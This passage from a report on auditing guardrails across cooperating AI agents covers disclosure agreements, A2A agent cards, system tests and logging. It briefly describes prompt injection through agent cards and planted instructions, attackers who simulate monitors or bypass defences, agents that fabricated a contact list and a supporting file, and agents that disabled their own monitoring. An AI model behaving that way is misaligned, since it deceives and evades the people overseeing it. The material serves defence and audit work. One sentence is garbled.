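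| Disclosure | Each side states which data its guardrails mask or require, which actions need approval, and what happens when a check breaks |
| Notice of changes | Ten working days before changing a disclosed setting; immediately after an emergency change |
| Liability | The side that broke the minimum pays for the harm; signed logs from both sides count as evidence |

The company can enforce parts of a minimum at its own boundary, for example by masking account numbers before a summary leaves its systems. It can't observe whether the firm's agent later forwards the summary, so any limit on forwarding depends on the firm's honesty or an outside inspection.

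Disclosure would reveal conflicts before they stopped any work. If the firm's guardrail required full account numbers, as the mail team's once did, the company would know in advance that the firm would reject its masked summaries. Notice has to cover stricter settings as well as looser ones, because a new requirement can block legitimate documents. The notice requirement also needs an emergency exception, since a firm under attack can't wait ten days to tighten a guardrail.

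Liability is harder to settle when both sides kept to the agreement and their settings caused harm only in combination. The contract could split the cost equally in such cases or assign it to the side that took the irreversible step. Ana might receive compensation under either rule, but she would not get her data back.

The security minimum also has to be outside the agents' control. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes protocols in which agents negotiate how to communicate. A hostile agent could claim a compatibility problem and persuade another to switch from structured data to free text, which is harder to check. According to the paper, ways of enforcing a security minimum during such negotiations are unexplored. A company can avoid the problem by fixing the permitted formats and channels in software that its agent can't change.

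An agent may also communicate outside the agreed channel. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. A framework that monitors only its own channel would miss those messages.

### What Agent2Agent lets an agent declare

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a standard for delegating work from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard and that it moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. A2A treats the other agent as opaque by design, so the agent that delegates a task can follow its progress but cannot access the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

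Before delegating, an agent reads the other agent's card, a file that describes that agent and how to contact it. The card has 14 standard fields, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which describes each one, lists none for guardrails.

| What a partner may want to know | Where the card states it |
|---|---|
| Who provides the agent | Provider field, supported by an optional signature |
| What the agent can do | Description and list of skills, mostly in free text |
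| How a caller proves its identity | Security fields |
| Which data the agent blocks or masks | No standard field |
| Which actions need human approval | No standard field |
| What happens when a check breaks | No standard field |
| When the guardrails last changed | No standard field; the card gives only the agent's version |

Extensions are a better place than the free text for a provider to describe its guardrails, because other organisations' software couldn't reliably compare free-text descriptions. Each extension has a unique address and can carry its own settings, so partners could define one that states whether an agent masks account numbers. A provider can also mark an extension as required, which obliges the caller to understand and comply with it, but this doesn't prove that the provider follows its own rules.

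Some additions to A2A already address security. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, has one for security and monitoring. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), a draft specification, includes sections on explicit permission grants between organisations and on the order of steps for changing a policy. An addition can help partners only if they all adopt it.

A signature shows who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) stresses that it doesn't show the card is true. The card's free text is also a risk, because the caller's model reads it when choosing an agent. A hostile provider could write instructions there, exaggerate its agent's accuracy or list skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

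Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker that combines format rules, text analysis and a model judge. The best judge caught 97.0% of attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. On a set of invented cards, detection rates for nine judges ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, so a company can't assume that the model it already uses will detect attacks reliably. The researchers found only 310 public cards after probing 36.1 million domains, although organisations can also share cards privately.

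### How much to disclose

Besides revealing conflicts, disclosing configurations can show that two agents use the same model and may therefore miss the same errors. But it can help attackers. If a firm reveals that payments above $500 need approval, an attacker can split a $900 payment in two to avoid the check.

Disclosure weakens some guardrails more than others. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites an experiment with a safeguard that made an agent redo suspicious actions. Attackers who knew when this happened, or could simulate the monitor, gained a substantial advantage. A second safeguard, which passed every critical action to a trusted model, remained effective. Similarly, an attacker gains little from knowing that a person approves every new email address, but could gain a lot from knowing a classifier's threshold or which phrases are blocked.

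Secrecy is still weak protection. The same paper cites tests in which attackers bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the settings can still send many messages and learn from the refusals.

Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some triggers secret even from partners. If agents share a limited resource, the platform may slow or stop them when total use gets too high, and agents that knew the exact level could exploit it. But partners then can't easily check whether the platform applies the limit fairly.

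One compromise is to certify a fact without revealing the details behind it. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has enough funds without disclosing its balance. An outside assessor could certify that the firm's agent needs approval before forwarding client data, without publishing how the guardrail recognises such data. The assessor would need to renew the certificate whenever the relevant settings changed. A2A could help distribute the certificate, because it lets a provider give authenticated callers a longer card than the public one.

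For most partners, I would be inclined to no single rule. -->

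## Testing and auditing the joint configuration

Central rules and agreements between organisations set out how guardrails should behave, but a company still has to check whether they do. It has to audit the joint configuration, because auditing each agent separately would miss failures like the one where the records agent's masking stopped working in the middle of a chain.

### An audit in seven steps

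1. List every agent with its owner, its tools, its routes to other agents, and the versions of its model and guardrail configuration.
2. List the events in each kind of task and mark which guardrail checks each one. Count a guardrail only if the log of an actual run contains its verdict.
3. Search the rules for contradictions, and confirm that every legitimate task has at least one version that passes all of them.
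4. Compute the closure of the agents' capabilities and look for forbidden results.
5. Test the assembled system, including its behaviour when parts of it fail.
6. Compare the running settings with the ones the owners approved.
7. After a relevant change, repeat the steps it affects.

The list in the first step has to cover more than an ordinary inventory. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire, begins with a question about whether an organisation keeps a complete and current record of its AI systems. Such a record could include all three agents in the customer-service example and still omit the routes between them, especially indirect ones such as a shared file. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written in July 2026 by the company behind a private standard for AI agents, lists other things an assessment may need to cover, including prompts, memory,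 credentials, approval points, and limits on how much an agent may spend or how often it may act.

The first four steps mostly involve reading and calculation, so they come before the tests, which are slower and cost more. Auditors should repeat steps 2 to 4 after any repairs, because a repair can expose a new problem, such as the conflict over account numbers.

AIUC recommends that the reviewers be independent of the people who build and run the system. The reviewers also need access to every agent's settings, which is hard to get when an agent belongs to another company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* advise companies to write audit requirements into vendors' contracts and to track each finding until someone fixes it. Without such a contract, the auditor has to mark the vendor's guardrails as unknown and assume the worst about them in step 4.

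Suppose an auditor examines the company's original setup, in which each team wrote its checks as input or output guardrails. The findings for steps 5 to 7 are invented to illustrate what those steps can reveal.

| Step | Finding | Repair | Responsible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List | The mail agent can write to a calendar that outside partners can read | Remove the permission | Mail team |
| 2. Coverage | No guardrail checks the lookup or the email | Attach checks to the lookup tool and the sending tool | Records team and mail team |
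| 3. Contradictions | One check masks account numbers and the other requires them | Identify accounts by a separate reference number | Head of customer service decides; mail team changes its rule |
| 4. Closure | Ana's request can reach Ben's record, and the mail agent can send it to any address | Tie lookups to the signed-in customer; require approval for new addresses | Records team; mail team |
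| 5. Tests | When the records agent replies late, the front agent restarts the task and the accountant gets two emails | Make the sending tool refuse a second email for the same task | Mail team |
| 6. Comparison | A classifier has a looser threshold than the approved one because an engineer changed it during an outage | Restore the approved version; make emergency changes expire | Mail team |
| 7. Repetition | Nobody has to report a vendor's model update | Make every update a reason to repeat the tests | Head of customer service |

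The head of customer service appears in the table because settling the contradiction takes authority over both teams.

### Testing the assembled system

A system-level test runs all the agents in the configuration the company plans to deploy. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of actions in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real customers and services. The company then adds complexity as its trust in the controls grows, gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. Reid and colleagues also recommend combining simulations with data from real use, comparing the results with a suitable baseline, and having people try to make the system fail.

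For the account summaries, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Agents and data | Possible harm outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records and mail agents, invented customers, and a fake sending tool that only stores emails | None |
| 2 | All three agents and many requests in a row, with the same invented customers and fake tool | None |
| 3 | All three agents and past requests with the personal details replaced, while staff try to misuse the system | Small, if someone failed to replace a detail |
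| 4 | The live system for 1% of customers, with an employee approving every email | An employee may approve a wrong email |

The baseline could be the error rate of the employees who used to send the summaries. Without a baseline, the company can't tell whether two wrong emails in a thousand is an improvement.

Long test runs matter because some failures take time to develop. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while four agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A test that ended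 after one request and one reply would have missed most of this failure.

Testers also need to repeat each run, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If an agent misdirects an email in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misdirected email in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

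Even a careful test may not predict how a system behaves in use. Reid and colleagues note that agents and the links between them can change after deployment, that agents adapt to one another, and that thorough evaluation can become prohibitively expensive. Existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations, which leave what Reid and colleagues call a "wide validity gap" between the test and the deployed system.

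### Breaking things on purpose

Testers can also inject faults, which means deliberately breaking part of the system. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this at handoffs and wherever agents use memory, tools or outside services. Testers then measure whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers.

| Fault | What the tester does | Acceptable result | Result that needs a repair |
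|---|---|---|---|
| Missing agent | Switches off the records agent | The front agent tells Ana about the delay | The mail agent sends an empty or invented summary |
| Delayed reply | Holds back the records agent's reply for ten minutes | One email, after a new check of Ana's permissions | Two emails, or one sent after the company locked Ana's account |
| Contradictory results | Makes the lookup tool return two addresses for the accountant | The front agent asks Ana which is right | The mail agent picks one |
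| Broken check | Makes the sending tool's classifier time out | The email waits | The email leaves unchecked |

Testing the agents separately would show little about the first three faults, because the harm depends on what one agent does when another misbehaves. The mail agent can pass all its own tests and still send two emails if the front agent starts the task twice.

The employee who approves new addresses is also part of the system. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. For past cases, the company can have people work out the right answers without time pressure, then compare those answers with reviewers' decisions under a normal workload. If reviewers catch only a few of the errors, the company shouldn't count human approval as a strong guardrail in step 2.

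### Why nobody can test every combination

A system with *n* on/off settings has 2ⁿ possible configurations, so ten settings give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. If each run takes ten minutes, running every configuration of twenty settings once would take about 20 years, and each configuration needs many runs.

Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of settings instead of every configuration. For any two settings, the tests must include both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off. A single test covers many pairs at once, so the number of tests grows slowly. Five tests are enough for four settings, which have 16 configurations:

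| Test | Handoff form has an address field | Employee approves recipients | Agents may take addresses from the customer's file | Filter for abusive requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | The front agent asks Ana to repeat the address |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On | The employee rejects an old address |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On | Correct address |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On | Correct address |
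| 5 | On | On | On | Off | Correct address |

No email goes to the wrong person in the five tests. But the summary would go to Ana's former accountant if three settings were combined: the form has no address field, agents are allowed to use the customer's file, and nobody approves recipients. None of the tests includes all three. Counting misdirected emails would therefore not reveal the problem, but investigating why the employee rejected an address in test 2 might.

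Covering every triple of settings would find a failure that depends on three of them. For four on/off settings, this takes eight tests, one for each configuration in which an even number of settings is on. For twenty settings, eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair and 18 can cover every triple. Tests that cover every triple can still miss a failure that depends on four settings. Zhang and colleagues found three-update failures that their pair tests had missed, so combinations larger than pairs matter in practice.

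The savings also depend on each test exercising all of its settings. If the lookup tool blocks a request, the sending tool never runs, so the test covers none of the pairs that involve the sending tool's settings. Testers need to check which guardrails produced a verdict in each run and add tests for any missing pairs. There are more combinations to test if thresholds have several levels or the order of checks can vary.

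A reasonable compromise is to cover pairs of settings across the whole system and triples among the settings that affect an irreversible action. If only five on/off settings affect the sending tool, the company can test all 32 of their configurations. The closure from step 4 helps the company choose which settings to test more thoroughly, because it identifies which capabilities lead to a forbidden result.

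### Records that explain a failure

If the failure with the old address happens to a real customer, an investigator will need the whole chain of events in one place, linked by a common task number, to find the cause.

| Event | Agent and configuration version | Verdict | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Front agent 7, version 12 | Allow | Ana gives her new accountant's address |
| Handoff | Front agent 7 to records agent 3 | No check | "Send it to her accountant", with no address |
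| Lookup | Records agent 3, version 8 | Allow | Ana's record, which includes an old address |
| Handoff | Records agent 3 to mail agent 11 | No check | Masked summary and the old address |
| Email | Mail agent 11, version 21 | Allow | The recipient matches the address in the handoff |

The investigator can see that the front agent left out the address at the first handoff. The final check ran, but it compared the recipient with the second handoff instead of Ana's request. Without the version number, the investigator might examine the mail agent's current settings, which may have changed since. Each copy of the agent needs its own identity, because the company might run twenty mail agents with only some on version 21.

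AIUC recommends recording inputs and outputs, retrieved content, the details and results of tool calls, the identities and permissions used, guardrail verdicts, human approvals and overrides, and the consequences of each action. The record should also link each agent to the person or team responsible for it. Reid and colleagues warn that this link breaks if several people share an agent's credentials, or if an agent serves many people and the log doesn't show who requested each task.

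Even a complete record may not show a single cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures whose decisive step is hard to find from failures that have no decisive step, because many reasonable actions caused the harm together. Ana's case is close to the second kind, since a short handoff, an address from the file and a check against the handoff could each be sensible in another workflow. The company therefore has to assign responsibility in advance, for instance by naming an owner for the whole task.

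Specialists disagree about recording a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. The security vendor Pillar Security recommends it in its guide *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging*, because tool calls alone may not explain why an agent used a sensitive tool. AIUC objects that the displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its action, and that storing it creates privacy and security risks. Reid and colleagues accept that the reasoning can mislead but consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. The company could keep the reasoning for investigations and check it against the other records. It should judge whether an email was authorised by looking at the request, the permissions and the approval, which don't require an explanation from the model.

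Logs from different vendors may be incompatible. Two drafts published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, propose solutions, but neither is a standard. *Agent Audit Trail* describes existing formats as inconsistent, vulnerable to undetected changes, and unable to link actions reliably to agents. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes passing audit information along with the task so that the records connect the user's intent, each delegation, the authorisation and the action. This would help the company and the accounting firm match their logs if both adopted it.

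Detailed logs can themselves leak data. The company can store Ana's record number in the log instead of her full record, and let only investigators look up the rest.

### Settings that drift and the right to edit them

Configuration drift occurs when the running settings move away from the approved ones. For example, an engineer might loosen a threshold during an outage and forget to restore it. Software can detect this by regularly comparing the running settings with the approved version. But the comparison won't detect changes that leave the settings the same, such as a vendor changing how a setting works or a developer moving an agent to a different place in the chain.

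The company should therefore also send test events that a guardrail ought to block. For example, it could have the mail agent try to send a made-up account number to an address the company controls. If the email arrives, the guardrail isn't working, even if its settings match the approved version.

Some changes call for a reassessment as well as a comparison. AIUC's list of triggers includes changes to models, prompts, guardrails, tools, permissions, approval thresholds, delegation and monitoring, as well as incidents and near misses. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment when the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. This can be hard to show for cooperating agents. For example, a new masking rule in the lookup tool changes the text that the sending tool's classifier reads, so the mail team's tests need repeating even though that team changed nothing. As a rough rule,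 a new tool or route calls for steps 1 to 6, an edited rule for steps 2 to 6, and a new model version for steps 5 and 6.

Drift is easier to prevent if few people can change the settings. AIUC-1, AIUC's standard, requires companies to document which changes need approval, including adding or removing a guardrail, and to name an accountable person for each. It also calls for limiting who can configure a system and reviewing access rights at least every quarter. A quarterly review alone could leave a former employee with access for three months, so the company should also withdraw access when someone changes jobs. Emergency changes can expire after a day unless the owner approves them.

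In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. An agent's account should have no permission to change guardrails, monitoring or logs, so that a misread instruction can't weaken them. The agent may propose a change, but a person should approve it from an account that no agent can use.

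*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but a company that uses such agents has similar reasons to keep them away from the controls that restrict them.

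### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

The EU AI Act has binding requirements relevant to these audits. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control. When these requirements start to apply depends on the type of system, and an agent that only sends account summaries may not count as high-risk. The logging articles don't require anyone to test several agents together. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard linked to the Act, describes common requirements for logging events in AI systems. Other laws can still apply to the outcome. For example, if Ben's data reaches Ana's accountant, data-protection law applies no matter how many agents took part.

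AIUC-1 is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by requiring it in a contract. It calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, and for logs that support investigations and audits. According to Reid and colleagues, the standard requires logging the full chain of agents' actions. Other measures for groups of agents are optional, such as preventing an agent from silently inheriting broader permissions from the agent that manages it.

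None of AIUC-1's general requirements specifically calls for checking whether agents' guardrails contradict each other or working out what the agents can do together. The usefulness of an audit for checking the joint configuration therefore depends largely on which system the auditor examines. AIUC defines an agentic system as containing one or more agents, so an audit could cover all three agents in the example. But if the mail agent's vendor obtained a certificate for that agent alone, the certificate would show little about the account summaries. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't establish that a particular deployment has suitable settings.

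NIST, the US standards agency, is working on guidance closer to this subject. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a set of security controls adapted from a general baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a multi-agent overlay among its proposed topics. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026.) When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the only outline available there was for predictive AI, so companies can't yet use a multi-agent overlay as an audit checklist.

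The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is also voluntary. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, limiting their communication to intended channels, and testing the controls with people and AI systems before deployment. The limit on channels would apply to the calendar in the worked audit. The guidance doesn't explain how to find contradictory rules.

OWASP's list of security risks for agents is also only advice, and following it earns a company no certification. The list includes cascading failures, in which one agent's fault spreads to others. Pillar Security connects this risk to missing records of tool calls and handoffs. A company can use the list to choose faults for step 5.

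### Whether audits prevent failures

No published study appears to show that auditing a joint configuration reduces failures. Such a study would have to compare similar groups of agents with and without audits, and data for that comparison are scarce. According to Reid and colleagues, incident databases mostly contain harms that became public, while failures that companies discover internally remain unreported.

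Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the professional body for US accountants has joined AIUC to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partnership may make audits more consistent, but it isn't evidence that they work. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes new certifications as claims that earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and places AIUC-1 at the start of that process. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in such audits and states that assurance doesn't guarantee safety. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can give many companies the same false confidence.

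There is better evidence that system-level tests find problems that separate tests miss. For example, when Alotaibi and Ahmed combined safeguards, the combination refused harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. But finding a problem prevents harm only if someone fixes it and the test resembles real use closely enough.

A company can test how well its audit finds faults by having someone outside the audit team plant some in a copy of the system, such as a disabled check, a contradictory rule or an unlisted route. If the auditors find 14 of 20 planted faults, they missed 30%. With so few faults, the audit's long-run miss rate for faults of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The rate may be higher for real faults, because they can include kinds that nobody thought to plant.
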